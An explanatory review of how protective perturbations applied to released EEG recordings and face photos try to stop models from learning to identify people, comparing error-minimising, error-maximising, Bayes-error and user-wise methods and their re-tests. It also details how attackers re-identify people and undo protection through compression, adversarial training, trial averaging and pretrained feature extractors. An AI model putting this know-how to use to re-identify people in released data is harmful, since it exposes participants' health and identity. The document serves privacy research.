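# Can Perturbing Only the Training Data Stop a Model from Identifying People in Unperturbed Data?

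## Protecting the training data, the test data, or both

Training-only protection is a way to release personal data, such as brain recordings or photos, without teaching machine-learning models to identify the people in it. Before release, the data owner adds a small change, called a perturbation, to each recording or photo. A model trained on the perturbed data should still learn its intended task but fail to recognise the same people later in *clean data*, which has no protective perturbation. The idea comes from work on *unlearnable examples*, which are training data perturbed so that a model trained on them performs badly on clean data.

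### A dataset that reveals its participants

Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. One common use is to train a computer program, called a decoder, to identify which movement a person is imagining. Decoders could help people with severe paralysis control a device, and laboratories share recordings so that others can train them. One widely used public dataset, BCI Competition IV-2a, contains recordings of nine people, each on two different days. Each day, each person completed 288 trials, imagining moving the left hand, the right hand, both feet or the tongue in each trial.

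Each of these short recordings, or trials, is labeled with the imagined movement and a number that stands for the person. Developers need the number to know which trials belong together, because brain signals differ a lot between people. But the labels also let anyone use the same files to train both a *task model*, which learns the data's intended use (here, telling the movements apart), and an *identity classifier*, which learns which known person a recording comes from.

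Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), in *User-wise Perturbations for User Identity Protection in EEG-Based BCIs*, trained task models and identity classifiers on the first day's recordings and tested them on the second day's. Across three neural network designs, the task models classified 62 to 66% of the movements correctly, against a *chance level* (the accuracy of random guessing) of 25%. Although the recordings were made to decode movement, the identity classifiers were more accurate, identifying the person correctly 88 to 99% of the time. Their chance level was about 11%, which is 1 divided by the number of people when all are equally likely.

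This also holds for more than nine people and for methods other than neural networks. In *Riemannian Suppression of Cross-Session Identity Leakage in Motor-Imagery EEG*, Muhaimin and Nagarajan (2026) used methods based on how the signals at different electrodes vary together. Their best classifier reached 90.8% on both the same nine people and a second dataset of 54. Those figures are for single trials, but someone who downloads a session has all of its trials. Pooling fifty trials into one decision raised a simple matching rule from 88.3% to 100% on the small dataset and from 82.5% to 90.7% on the large one.

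Pooling matters because the practical worry is often *session linkage*, which means deciding whether two separately released recording sessions come from the same person. Meng, Jiang and colleagues (2024) give two scenarios in *User Identity Protection in EEG-based Brain-Computer Interfaces*. In the first, a company collects several sessions from each volunteer, and the more EEG it can link to one volunteer, the more accurately it can detect depression or seizures that the volunteer never agreed to disclose. In the second, several hospitals contribute seizure recordings, and someone who can tell which sessions belong to the same patient can work out how well each hospital's treatment is going.

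Deleting names does not help much here. Sun, Mao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Privacy Preservation in Brain-Computer Interfaces* that the identifying features come from a person's brain structure and habitual responses, so they remain after the data's owner removes names and device numbers. Still, linking a stranger's sessions does not by itself reveal the stranger's name. Pernet, Arvaneh and colleagues (2026), in *An expert consensus on identification likelihood in NeuroImaging data*, classed EEG as "distinctive" and not as "identifiable". EEG can single people out, but naming the person in a recording requires another recording labelled with that person's name, and few such reference collections are public.

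Consumer headsets could fill that gap. An app paired with one can receive the raw signal without a further permission prompt, and a user account supplies the name. *BrainPhone* (Mandal, Arisoy and colleagues, 2026) used four electrodes of a commercial headset to identify the wearer among 20 people, with 90.89% accuracy while they spoke and 83.42% while they listened (chance is 5%). These figures probably overstate the attack's accuracy, because each person's recordings all come from one day and a random split puts neighbouring moments of the same recording in both the training and the test data.

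### Four combinations, and who controls them

The *attacker* is anyone who trains or uses a model to identify people from released data. The attacker needs labelled data to train the model and other data in which to identify people. Either dataset can be clean or protected.

| Training data | Data the model later meets | Typical situation | What identification accuracy measures |
|---|---|---|---|
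| Clean | Clean | No protection | How much identity this kind of model can extract |
| Protected | Clean | *Training-only protection*: a perturbed public dataset, then ordinary recordings | Whether the model learned identity despite the perturbation |
| Clean | Protected | A perturbed photo reaches an existing face recogniser | Whether the perturbation misleads a model already able to recognise the person |
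| Protected | Protected | *Two-sided protection*: one owner alters every session | Whether the attacker can match protected sessions with each other |

Data owners can't control what happens to their data after they release it. *Adversarial Attacks for Good* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a survey of protective perturbations for images, bases its whole framework on this asymmetry between an owner who commits to one perturbation and an attacker who can then respond to it. The attacker can compress or restore the images, or use *adversarial training*, which means training on inputs altered to cause errors, so that the model relies less on fragile patterns. The attacker also chooses the model, so the owner has to compute the perturbation on a substitute, called a *surrogate model*, and hope that it also works on the attacker's model.

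The owner also cannot take the data back when better models arrive. In *Threat Vectors and the State of the Art in Defense Methods*, Bagley, Rose and colleagues (2026) describe an attacker who stores brain recordings now because future models will extract more information from them. They recommend basing retention policies on the decoding risk expected over the whole storage period, which has no end for a public dataset.

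The data a model is later used on are even harder to protect. Someone who took part in the movement study might buy a headset three years later, or go to a hospital for an epilepsy test. The laboratory doesn't control those devices, and nobody adds a protective pattern to their recordings. Similarly, a person can perturb a portrait before posting it, and a scraper may then add it to a training set. But the finished model will also be used on unperturbed images, such as a friend's snapshot or a frame from a shop camera. So for public datasets and scraped photos, the usual case is protected training data and clean test data.

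Protecting both the training and test data makes sense when one owner passes every session through the same procedure and no clean copy is in circulation, as Muhaimin and Nagarajan assume. This assumption fits the hospital scenario, where the concern is linking sessions within a single collection. The assumption fails once a clean recording of the same person appears elsewhere.

Protecting only the training data also has a weakness, because the attacker chooses which data to train on. Someone who already holds named headset recordings can train on those, then run the classifier on the laboratory's protected release to see who took part (third row of the table). This attacker never trains on the perturbed data, so a perturbation designed to spoil training can't do so. It might still confuse the classifier, but the owner would need separate evidence for that.

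### Cloaks and anonymisation

The third row has its own literature. A cloak is a perturbation that makes an existing recogniser misread a photo. Zhang and colleagues treat cloaks and unlearnable examples as different families because they have to work at different moments: a cloak when a recogniser processes the picture, an unlearnable example when a model trains on it. Success at one does not imply success at the other. (The boundary is not perfectly clean. Fawkes, a well-known tool that the survey lists among the cloaks, targets the photos from which a face-tracking service learns.)

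Anonymisation instead tries to remove the identity from the data. A detailed MRI scan of the head includes the face, which software can reconstruct and match with photographs. In the ratings of Pernet and colleagues, on a scale from 1 to 5, removing the face lowers the likelihood of re-identification from 4 to 2, but the likelihood of singling someone out only from 5 to 4, because the brain's own anatomy is distinctive. Voice anonymisation similarly replaces the speaker's voice and keeps the words. For EEG, Fuhrmeister, Pelzer and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Privacy and Utility*, use a neural network to re-synthesise sleep recordings. They aim to keep what a sleep-stage classifier needs and remove what identifies the sleeper.

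Perturbing only the training data leaves the identifying signal in that data. On the nine-person dataset, Chen and colleagues measured a correlation of 0.88 to 0.96 between original and perturbed trials, where 1 would mean an identical shape. Anyone who knows the perturbation can subtract it to recover the original, as Meng and colleagues note. The protection relies on the model learning something other than the identifying signal during training.

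### Why a low score on protected test data is ambiguous

Suppose an owner perturbs both sessions of the nine-person dataset, trains an identity classifier on the first, and finds that it scores 11% on the second, which is chance level. Two very different classifiers could produce this score, so it does not by itself show complete protection.

The owner could use a *user-wise perturbation*, which adds one fixed pattern per person to all of that person's data. The pattern could be a faint square wave with a different rhythm for each of the nine people. The wave is a *shortcut*, an easy pattern that predicts the label in training but is absent or uninformative later. The classifier learns to identify people by their waves instead of their brain signals. If the owner then adds new, unrelated waves to the second session, the classifier can do no better than chance.

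A classifier that has learned to tell the nine people apart can still score 11% if the perturbation on the second session misleads it, as a cloak would. A classifier that never learned to identify them gets the same score, so the owner can distinguish the two only by testing on unperturbed recordings. On those, the classifier that never learned stays near 11%, while the other may rise towards the 90% that unprotected classifiers reach. Chen and colleagues raised this concern about an earlier method from their own group, adding that test data in practice are usually unperturbed.

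A high score on protected test data can also mislead. If the owner reuses the same nine waves in the second session, the classifier can identify nearly everyone from the waves alone, without having learned anything about brains. Meng and colleagues mention as a possible feature that a user-wise pattern can itself serve to identify the user, but this works against an owner who wants to protect both the training and the test data. A *sample-wise perturbation*, which the owner computes separately for each recording or photo, at least avoids adding the same pattern to all of a person's data.

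Testing on clean data removes this confusion, but a low identification score there isn't enough to show that the protection works. The same kind of classifier has to do well when trained on clean data, or there was no identity leakage to prevent. Meng and colleagues left an emotion-recognition dataset out of their main results for roughly this reason, since identification reached only 34.22% even without protection. The task model also has to keep working, because an owner could defeat any identity classifier by releasing pure noise.

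### Two questions about leakage

The discussion so far concerns an attacker who deliberately trains an identity classifier. Most experiments test whether such a classifier, trained on protected data, can recognise people in clean data. But many users of a released dataset instead train a task model and share it, and that model may have learned identity information as well.

The inner layers of a task model turn a recording *x* into a list of numbers, the vector *F*(*x*), and a final layer *C* predicts the movement from that vector. To check whether the vector also identifies the person, an attacker could discard *C*, feed in recordings of known people, and train a small classifier *D* to identify the person from *F*(*x*). This is easy if vectors from the same person lie close together. *F* then works as a *feature extractor*, a term also used for the (often pretrained) models that face recognition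 services use to turn a photo into such a vector.

The method works well on unprotected EEG. Meng and colleagues trained *F* for the task, trained *D* on the resulting features, and identified people with an average accuracy of 70.01% across three network designs and seven datasets of 8 to 292 people. Without protection, the features of large pretrained EEG models also reveal identity. Lin, Wu and Jung (2026), in *The Identity Trap in EEG Foundation Models*, examined three of these models on four datasets. Further training on the task raised the share of feature variation associated with the person in all 12 pairings, by 10 to 63 percentage points. In *DEFT* (2026), a simple classifier recovered identity more easily from a pretrained model's features than from raw EEG features, while task labels became only modestly easier to recover.

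Protection could settle the first question and leave the second open. The square wave disrupts identity training because it predicts the identity label, but it doesn't predict the movement, since every participant imagined all four movements. A task model therefore gains little by learning the wave and continues to learn from the brain signal. This keeps the data useful, but the brain signal also carries identity, so the model's features may still reveal who the participants are.

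The argument depends on the task label varying within each person, and in medical data it often does not. Lin and colleagues discuss a stress dataset in which 14 of 17 people have the same label in all of their recordings, so a model can predict the label by recognising the person. An earlier evaluation, with the same people in the training and test data, reported an accuracy of 0.90 at best. With no people in common, the three pretrained models scored between 0.43 and 0.50, no better than guessing between two options. In data like these, a user-wise pattern would also predict the label, and a task model might learn the pattern instead of either the person or the stress.

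## Theory: how an added pattern displaces identity, and what can be guaranteed

An owner can draw a square wave by hand, but most methods compute the perturbation. The ideal perturbation would give any model trained on the protected data the highest possible error on clean data. *Adversarial Examples Make Strong Poisons* (Fowl, Chiang and colleagues, 2021) states this as an optimisation problem but does not solve it directly, because even a slight improvement to the perturbation would require tracing its effect through a complete training run. Researchers instead solve easier problems, commonly finding a perturbation that either lowers or raises the error on the perturbed data, and then check whether accuracy on clean data has fallen.

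### Training data that are too easy

Huang, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Unlearnable Examples*, introduced the *error-minimising* objective:

min over *θ* of Σᵢ [ min over *δᵢ* of *L*( *f*(*xᵢ* + *δᵢ*; *θ*), *yᵢ* ) ], with every |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε*

Here *xᵢ* is a recording or photo, *yᵢ* is its label (the person, when the task is identification) and *δᵢ* is the perturbation. The model *f* has weights *θ*, and *L* is the loss, a measure of error that training reduces. The bound *ε* limits the size of the perturbation. For photos it is usually 8/255, so no colour value may change by more than 8 steps on a scale from 0 to 255.

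The owner adjusts both a surrogate model's weights and the perturbations to lower the same loss. The owner trains the surrogate for a few steps, then holds its weights fixed and moves each perturbation slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, trimming any that exceed the bound. The owner repeats both steps until the surrogate makes almost no errors on the perturbed data.

When an attacker trains a new identity classifier on the perturbed data, the perturbation at first predicts the person more reliably than the brain signal or the face does, so relying on it lowers the loss fastest. The network soon gives nearly all its probability to the right person, and learning almost stops, because the standard classification loss makes the size of each correction depend on the probability the network still gives to wrong answers. That probability falls from 0.89 when the network is guessing among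 nine people to 0.01 when it is 99% confident in the right one. Such small corrections do little to make the network learn brain or facial features, which are all it can use to identify people in clean data.

Huang and colleagues tested both sample-wise perturbations and one pattern per class (a user-wise perturbation, if the classes are people) on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures of ten kinds of object. After clean training, the network classified about 95% of clean test pictures correctly. The same network design classified 19.93% correctly after training with sample-wise perturbations and 16.42% with one pattern per class, where chance is 10%.

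Liu, Chen and Zhang (2026), in *Perturbation-Induced Linearization*, tested whether such networks respond to the perturbation. They took perturbations from training pictures, added them to unrelated test pictures, and counted how often the network gave the perturbation's label. This happened 96% of the time for their own method, but only 44% of the time for the error-minimising method. So the idea that the pattern predicts the label regardless of the underlying picture fits some perturbations much better than others.

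### Training data that mislead

Fowl and colleagues use the *error-maximising* objective:

max over *δ* of Σᵢ *L*( *f*(*xᵢ* + *δᵢ*; *θ*₀), *yᵢ* ), with every |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε*

The owner trains a model on clean data and then keeps its weights *θ*₀ fixed. The perturbed data are therefore hard for that model, but a new model can still fit them. In a targeted variant, the owner chooses a wrong label for each class and moves the pictures towards it. On ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes, the targeted version cut clean accuracy from 66.56% to 1.45%, while the untargeted version cut it only to 36.63%.

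Suppose the dataset contains Ana and Ben, and the owner alters Ana's photos to move them towards Ben. They still look like Ana to a human and are still labelled with her name, but they now contain features that the first model associates with Ben. A new model trained on them learns to predict "Ana" from those features. When it is given a clean photo of Ben, it predicts the wrong name.

Fowl and colleagues tested this explanation by relabelling the perturbed pictures with the wrong classes that the first model assigned to them. A network trained on the relabelled pictures performed almost as well on clean data as one trained on clean pictures. Random noise of the same size did little harm, leaving accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 90.52%, while error-maximising perturbations reduced it to 6.25%.

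Huang and colleagues had earlier reported that sample-wise perturbations of this type do not stop learning. The difference seems to come from the number of optimisation steps used to compute them. Liu and colleagues point out that 20 steps are too few, but 250 are enough. *Poisons that are learned faster are more effective* (2022) also reports that the perturbation behind the 6.25% result works less well if the attacker trains for fewer passes through the data.

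An accuracy of 6.25% is below chance level, which is a problem if the aim is privacy. A classifier that always confuses Ana with Ben has learned to tell them apart, and anyone with a few labelled clean photos can discover the swap and reverse it. Liu and colleagues point out that low accuracy does not prove that a model has learned no useful features. An owner who wants to hide identity should therefore aim for chance level, not zero. This applies to EEG too, since Chen and colleagues include both objectives among their four types of noise.

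### A worked example with two people

A small example shows what happens to the identifying signal. A classifier has to tell Ana (*u* = +1) from Ben (*u* = −1) using two measurements per trial. The first is a real feature, such as the strength of a brain rhythm:

*s* = *u*·*a* + N(0, 1)

Here *a* is the strength of the identity signal and N(0, 1) is random variation with mean 0 and variance 1. The second measurement, *p*, normally varies around zero with variance *σ*² and has nothing to do with identity. The owner adds +*b* to it in Ana's training data and −*b* in Ben's:

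*p* = *u*·*b* + N(0, *σ*²) in training, and *p* = N(0, *σ*²) in clean test data

The best linear rule for the protected data weights each measurement by how well it separates the two people relative to its variance. It computes *a*·*s* + (*b*/*σ*²)·*p* and answers "Ana" if the result is positive. In a clean trial, *p* contributes only noise. The score then has mean *u*·*a*² and variance *a*² + *b*²/*σ*², so the rule is right with probability

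Φ( *a*² / √(*a*² + *b*²/*σ*²) )

where Φ(*z*) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below *z*. With *a* = *b* = 1 and *σ* = 0.1, the rule computes *s* + 100*p* and is right 54% of the time. A rule trained on unprotected data uses *s* alone and is right 84% of the time. Chance level is 50%.

The protected rule gives *s* exactly the same weight as the unprotected one, and deep networks can also retain useful features after training on protected data. The protected rule fails because it also multiplies the ordinary variation in *p* by 100, which outweighs *s*. A faint pattern can be enough for the same reason. Accuracy depends on *b*/*σ*, not on *b* alone, so the owner can hide a small pattern where recordings naturally vary very little. If *b*/*σ* is 1 instead of 10, clean accuracy is 76%. A strong identity signal is harder to outweigh. With *a* = 3, an unprotected rule is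 almost always right, and the protected rule still has 81% accuracy with the original pattern.

If the attacker drops *p*, accuracy returns to 84%. The linear rule doesn't need retraining, although a deep network might, because it may have stopped learning before it made much use of *s*. For pictures, JPEG compression is roughly equivalent to dropping *p*, because it discards fine detail. In *Why Do Unlearnable Examples Work*, Zhu, Miao and colleagues (2026) trained networks on compressed versions of protected CIFAR-10 pictures. For all seven protection methods, average clean accuracy returned to between 80% and 84%, compared with 84% for clean pictures compressed in the same way. Some patterns are harder to remove. With the method of Liu and colleagues, accuracy was only 51% after moderate compression, but 77% after heavy compression.

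The attacker can also average the scores of 100 independent clean trials from one person. This leaves the mean unchanged and cuts the variance from 101 to 1.01, so accuracy is again 84%. The protected rule therefore needs about 100 trials to match the unprotected rule's accuracy with one, and an EEG session can easily contain that many. In practice the gain may be smaller, because trials from one session are not fully independent. If an electrode sits slightly differently that day, *p* may be off in the same direction in every trial, and averaging cannot remove that error.

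If the test data contain the same personal pattern as the training data, accuracy is close to 100%, because the pattern identifies the person, as with the reused square waves.

In all three cases, *s* is just as informative as it was before the owner perturbed the data, so the perturbation hides identity from a learner without deleting it.

### A guarantee for nearby models

The example assumes a particular learner, but an owner would prefer a limit on what any attacker can achieve. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2024) prove such a limit for a restricted set of models in *Provably Unlearnable Data Examples*. The owner trains a surrogate on the protected data, then adds random noise to all its weights and measures the altered model's accuracy on clean data. Repeating the last two steps 1,000 times gives a range of accuracies.

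Now suppose that the attacker's weights come from the same kind of random cloud, but with a centre up to a distance *η* away. With probability at least *q*, the attacker's clean accuracy is no higher than a value called the *certified (q, η)-learnability*. The owner finds it by looking up a high quantile of the measured accuracies:

*q*′ = Φ( Φ⁻¹(*q*) + *η*/*τ* )

where *τ* is the standard deviation of the weight noise. With *q* = 0.9, *η* = 1 and *τ* = 0.8, *q*′ is 0.994. The certified value is then the accuracy that 99.4% of the random models do not exceed, plus a margin for having only 1,000 of them. For CIFAR-10 it comes to between 13% and 15%, just above chance level.

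This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it covers random draws, whereas an attacker chooses weights by training. The surrogate has about 11 million weights, so noise of 0.8 on each one moves a typical draw about 2,650 units away from the centre (0.8 × √11,000,000). The centre may move by only 1 unit. A model that an attacker has tuned to lie within 1 unit of the centre is very unlike a typical draw, and the guarantee allows such exceptions.

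Wang and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on their protected pictures, and it reached 11.62% accuracy on clean pictures. They then attacked the protection by continuing training on 20% of the clean training set while limiting how far the weights could move. Accuracy rose to 72.37%, and most of the gain required moving the weights by a distance of no more than 1. The same attack reached only 12.98% on the surrogate used for the guarantee, which they had specially trained to tolerate noisy weights. So the bound describes networks with weights near the surrogate's fairly well, but not networks near one that an attacker would ordinarily train.

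The 72% shows that accurate models can lie very close to a protected one. The attack did not necessarily extract that much accuracy from the protected pictures, because it also used 10,000 clean ones, and in Huang and colleagues' experiments a network trained from scratch on that many clean pictures reached 84%. Enlarging the certified region is difficult because it requires more weight noise. Too much noise makes the random models inaccurate whatever the data, and that alone can make the certified value low.

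### Raising the error that no classifier can avoid

Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Provably Unlearnable Examples via Bayes Error Optimization*, published in November 2025, work with the *Bayes error*. This is the share of mistakes that even the best possible classifier makes, because the same input could belong to more than one class:

Bayes error = average over *x* of [ 1 − max over *c* of P(*y* = *c* | *x*) ]

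For Ana and Ben, the Bayes error is 16% when the classifier has only the real feature *s*. An error-minimising pattern *p* brings it close to zero in the training data, because *p* identifies the person. Zhang, Sun and colleagues instead raise the Bayes error by moving examples from different classes towards each other, so that their labels become ambiguous.

The true probabilities are unknown, so the method estimates them from neighbours. An example's label counts as uncertain if its most similar neighbours belong to several classes. The method then moves the examples in small steps that raise the estimated Bayes error, returning each example to its permitted range after every step. With small enough steps, the estimate for the perturbed data is provably never lower than the estimate for the original data. A corollary extends this guarantee to datasets in which some examples have to stay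 clean.

This theorem is about the perturbed training data, but an owner cares about accuracy on clean data, and the training data can become harder to classify without that accuracy falling. Suppose the owner halves the identity signal in the training data, so that *s* = *u*·0.5 + N(0, 1). The Bayes error of the training data rises from 16% to 31%. But the best rule is still to answer "Ana" when *s* is positive, and that rule is still right 84% of the time on clean data, so the owner has gained no protection.

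On CIFAR-10, the method raised the estimated Bayes error from about 6% to 25%, and a network trained entirely on the perturbed pictures scored 28.12% on clean ones, down from 95.12%. A Bayes error of 25% would still allow a classifier to be right about 75% of the time on the perturbed pictures, so the theorem does not explain most of the protection. Adversarial training raised clean accuracy to 74.5%, undoing much of that protection.

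### Do protected networks become more linear?

In January 2026, Liu and colleagues proposed that perturbations work by making deep networks behave more like linear models. A linear model only computes weighted sums of pixel values, so it can't learn complicated features. Their method therefore uses a linear model as the surrogate. It computes a perturbation that predicts the label by itself and also cancels whatever a linear model could use from the original picture. Computing the perturbations for CIFAR-10 took 41 seconds, compared with about 27 minutes for the error-minimising method and 11 hours for the error-maximising one. Training on the perturbed data lowered a deep network's accuracy on clean images from 92.11% to 12.77%.

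To measure linearity, they altered test pictures by one small step in the direction that most increases the network's loss. A single step does more damage when the loss changes nearly linearly, so they took a larger drop in accuracy as a sign of more linear behaviour. A step of 2/255 lowered accuracy by 68 percentage points when half of the training pictures were protected, compared with 49 points for a network trained only on clean pictures. With half of the pictures protected, all eight protection methods they examined made the drop larger.

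This evidence is indirect, since a network can be easy to fool for other reasons. Zhu and colleagues also make a good argument that linearity isn't the whole explanation. Linear models trained on protected CIFAR-10 pictures still reach more than 30% accuracy on clean ones, while deep networks can fall to 10%. If protection merely turned a deep network into a linear one, the two should do about equally well. Zhu and colleagues add that some effective perturbations are no easier for a linear model to separate than clean pictures.

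Liu and colleagues' own results suggest that the shortcut provides most of the protection. When they removed the part of the objective that makes the perturbation predict the label, clean accuracy was 90.71%, which is almost no protection. With only that part, clean accuracy was 13.12%. More linear behaviour may therefore be a side effect of learning the shortcut.

Zhu and colleagues prefer an explanation based on *mutual information*, a measure of how much one variable reveals about another. They measure it between a network's features for a protected picture and its features for the clean version. Protection methods that reduce mutual information more also tend to reduce accuracy more (rank correlation 0.78). They also prove an upper bound on mutual information that falls as the features within each class become more alike, assuming the features are roughly normally distributed. The bound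 helped them design a stronger perturbation, which brought accuracy down to 9.95%. However, the bound does not limit the accuracy an attacker can reach, and compression still restored accuracy to more than 80%.

### When only part of a dataset is protected

An attacker will often have a mixture of protected and clean data. Liu and colleagues claim that perturbing only part of a dataset cannot substantially lower accuracy, and call this a fundamental property of unlearnable examples. Their argument looks at a single training step. Let *α* be the protected share of the data. If the clean and protected examples push the weights in unrelated (orthogonal) directions, then for a small step

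change in clean loss = −(step size) × (1 − *α*) × ‖gradient of the clean loss‖²

The protected data then slow down learning from the clean data, but don't otherwise interfere with it.

The result depends on the directions being unrelated throughout training, but Liu and colleagues' own measurements show that they are not. They compared the directions using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. The similarity was between 0.62 and 0.73 at the start. After the first pass through the data, it was at least 0.99 for five of the eight methods, and it was not close to zero for all eight until the tenth pass. Early in training, a network can therefore learn much the same thing from protected pictures as from clean ones. The argument also does not rule out a perturbation that pushes against the clean data.

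The mixed-data results of Zhang, Sun and colleagues are a counterexample to the general claim. The table compares networks trained on all the CIFAR-10 pictures with networks trained only on the clean ones.

| Protection method | Share of training pictures protected | Clean accuracy, trained on all pictures | Clean accuracy, trained on clean pictures only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error-minimising, sample-wise | 80% | 86.85% | 84.30% |
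| Linear surrogate | 50% | 89.73% | 87.69% |
| Linear surrogate | 90% | 74.81% | 68.78% |
| Bayes-error optimisation | 50% | 69.68% | 91.16% |

For the error-minimising and linear-surrogate methods, adding the protected pictures raises accuracy slightly, as Liu and colleagues would expect. With Bayes-error optimisation, adding them lowers accuracy by 21 percentage points, probably because these pictures have moved towards other classes but keep their original labels, so they conflict with the clean pictures. The claim therefore applies to the eight methods Liu and colleagues tested, not to every possible perturbation.

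The half-and-half mixture in this counterexample seems to be an especially favourable case, since averaged over different mixtures, Bayes-error optimisation lowered accuracy by only 8% more than the error-minimising method did. An attacker who can recognise the protected pictures can also discard them and recover the 91.16% accuracy.

These are all object-recognition results, averaged over every class in the dataset. Identifying a person depends on whether the training set includes clean data of that person, and a dataset that is 99% clean can still contain no clean photo of Ana.

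Huang and colleagues tested a case like this by perturbing only the bird pictures in CIFAR-10. When they added the same pattern to the whole class, the network misclassified almost all clean bird pictures, while the other nine classes were largely unaffected. Liu and colleagues found the same with their method. Huang and colleagues then perturbed all the training photos of 50 people in a face dataset and left those of 10,525 others clean. On clean test photos, the network recognised the 50 protected people 16% of the time and everyone else 86% of the time. Protection can therefore work for a small minority of people, provided that all of their own training photos are perturbed.

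In the example with Ana and Ben, if 10% of each person's training trials are clean, *p* no longer reliably predicts the label, and a linear rule fitted by least squares gives it much less weight. Accuracy on clean test data rises from 54% to 77%. If half of the trials are clean, it returns to 84%. For faces, even one unprotected photo can matter if the attacker already has a good recogniser.

Such a recogniser doesn't have to learn from the protected person. Huang and colleagues also tested face verification, which compares the feature vectors of two photos to decide whether they show the same person. The network trained with 50 protected people could still verify those 50 well, because it had learned to compare faces from everyone else's photos. Verification fell close to guessing only when they perturbed the entire training set, which lowered the score from 0.9975 to 0.5321 on a scale where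 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. So protecting all of a person's photos can keep a newly trained classifier from learning to identify them, but it does not stop a feature extractor trained on other people from matching two clean photos of their face.

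## Comparisons of training-only protection with protection of every recording

Meng and colleagues adapted the error-minimising method to EEG to find a perturbation that hides the person's identity but leaves the imagined movement readable. Their results look strong, but later researchers disagree about whether the protection holds on clean data and about which recordings the original study perturbed.

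### A perturbation that spares the task

The owner first trains a surrogate with a feature extractor *F*′, a task classifier *C*′ and a user classifier *D*′, the same three parts as in the attack on task features. They learn together from each trial *x*, its task label *y* and the person *u*:

min over all weights of the average of [ *L*( *C*′(*F*′(*x*)), *y* ) + 0.1 · *L*( *D*′(*F*′(*x*)), *u* ) ]

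The owner then searches for a perturbation *δ*:

min over *δ* of [ MSE( *C*′(*F*′(*x* + *δ*)), *C*′(*F*′(*x*)) ) + *β* · *L*( *D*′(*F*′(*x* + *δ*)), *u* ) ]

MSE is the mean squared difference, so the first term keeps the surrogate's task output close to its output without the perturbation. The second term increases the surrogate's confidence in the right person, which turns the perturbation into a clue to identity. The weight *β* balances the two terms, and Meng and colleagues set it between 0.01 and 1 depending on the dataset.

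For sample-wise perturbations, the owner trains the surrogate for five passes through the data, adjusts each trial's perturbation in five small steps, and repeats this 30 times. After the first round, the surrogate trains on perturbed data. For user-wise perturbations, the owner trains the surrogate once, on clean data, then holds it fixed and adjusts one pattern per person, with a penalty that keeps the patterns small. The user-wise method is simpler because a dataset of 100 people needs only 100 patterns.

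A possible weakness of the simpler procedure is that its surrogate never trains on perturbed data, so the pattern suits a classifier that has already learned to recognise the people. The procedure does not check whether a new classifier, trained on perturbed data from the start, will ignore the brain signal.

Meng and colleagues repeated their attack on task features with perturbed recordings, training on one session and testing on the others. Average identification accuracy across the same seven datasets and three network designs fell from 70.01% to 21.36% with sample-wise perturbations and to 19.64% with user-wise perturbations. Chance level averages about 6% over these datasets, so a good deal of identity information remained. Average task accuracy fell only from 64.67% to about 62%.

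Individual results differ widely from these averages. On a dataset of 109 people imagining hand movements, user-wise patterns cut the identification accuracy of EEGNet, a compact network designed for EEG, from 51.48% to 5.90%, but barely changed that of a deeper network, DeepCNN (23.95% to 23.48%). The effect on task accuracy also varied. On a dataset of 35 people looking at flickering targets, sample-wise perturbations lowered the task accuracy of a third network, ShallowCNN, from 55.92% to 43.94%, while user-wise ones left it almost unchanged.

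Meng and colleagues always computed the perturbations with EEGNet, a convolutional network, which slides small filters along the recording. DeepCNN and ShallowCNN are also convolutional, so a different kind of network is a better test of transfer. The researchers tried a *long short-term memory* network (LSTM), which processes the recording one moment at a time. Its average identification accuracy fell from 55.27% to 48.25% with sample-wise perturbations and to 25.55% with user-wise ones.

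Those LSTM averages include two datasets on which it identified the person in fewer than 9% of trials even without protection. On the other five, its accuracy averaged 75% without protection, 65% with sample-wise perturbations and 33% with user-wise ones. The contrast was sharpest in recordings of 14 newborns with seizures, where the LSTM identified the infant 95.15% of the time without protection, 93.42% with sample-wise perturbations and 9.72% with user-wise ones. An owner who had tested only EEGNet would have judged sample-wise perturbations adequate on most of these datasets, and an attacker could have defeated them by using a different network.

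### The re-test on clean data

Chen and colleagues re-tested the user-wise method on unperturbed test data. They used the nine-person movement dataset, the 109-person dataset and a third in which 16 people saw feedback on whether a computer had read their choice correctly. Muhaimin and Nagarajan later reproduced the method on the nine-person dataset. The table gives identification accuracy in percent, before and after protection with user-wise patterns.

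| People in dataset | Network | Original study | Re-test on clean data | Later reproduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | EEGNet | 67.12 → 15.71 | 87.93 → 18.54 | 68.7 → 8.5 |
| 9 | DeepCNN | 72.84 → 48.60 | 92.79 → 85.43 | 66.2 → 15.6 |
| 9 | ShallowCNN | 87.89 → 18.94 | 99.02 → 71.77 | 89.5 → 19.9 |
| 109 | EEGNet | 51.48 → 5.90 | 53.99 → 53.14 | not tested |
| 109 | DeepCNN | 23.95 → 23.48 | 72.46 → 71.59 | not tested |
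| 109 | ShallowCNN | 67.02 → 15.60 | 87.39 → 87.68 | not tested |
| 16 | EEGNet | 56.52 → 14.37 | 41.43 → 46.98 | not tested |
| 16 | DeepCNN | 65.84 → 31.93 | 65.96 → 65.45 | not tested |
| 16 | ShallowCNN | 70.52 → 17.17 | 45.44 → 45.83 | not tested |

In the re-test, the patterns gave good protection in one of nine cases, EEGNet on the nine-person dataset. This was the easiest case because the attacker used the same network design as the surrogate and had the fewest people to tell apart. On the two larger datasets there was almost no protection, even against EEGNet.

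Despite this failure, user-wise patterns can work on clean data. Chen and colleagues' own four kinds of pattern brought identification close to chance level in most of their tests. Those patterns are fairly large, at 0.3 to 1 times the standard deviation of the person's recordings, whereas Meng and colleagues had to magnify theirs 25 times to make them visible in a plot. Size may explain part of the difference, though neither study tested the older method with patterns of different sizes.

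### Did the original study perturb its test data?

Chen and colleagues explain the gap between the original results and their own by saying that the earlier method requires perturbing both the training and the test data, which would make its low scores ambiguous. They are in a good position to know, since the two papers share an author, Dongrui Wu, and they call the earlier study their own previous work. But Muhaimin and Nagarajan describe the same method as perturbing only a training release and testing against clean data.

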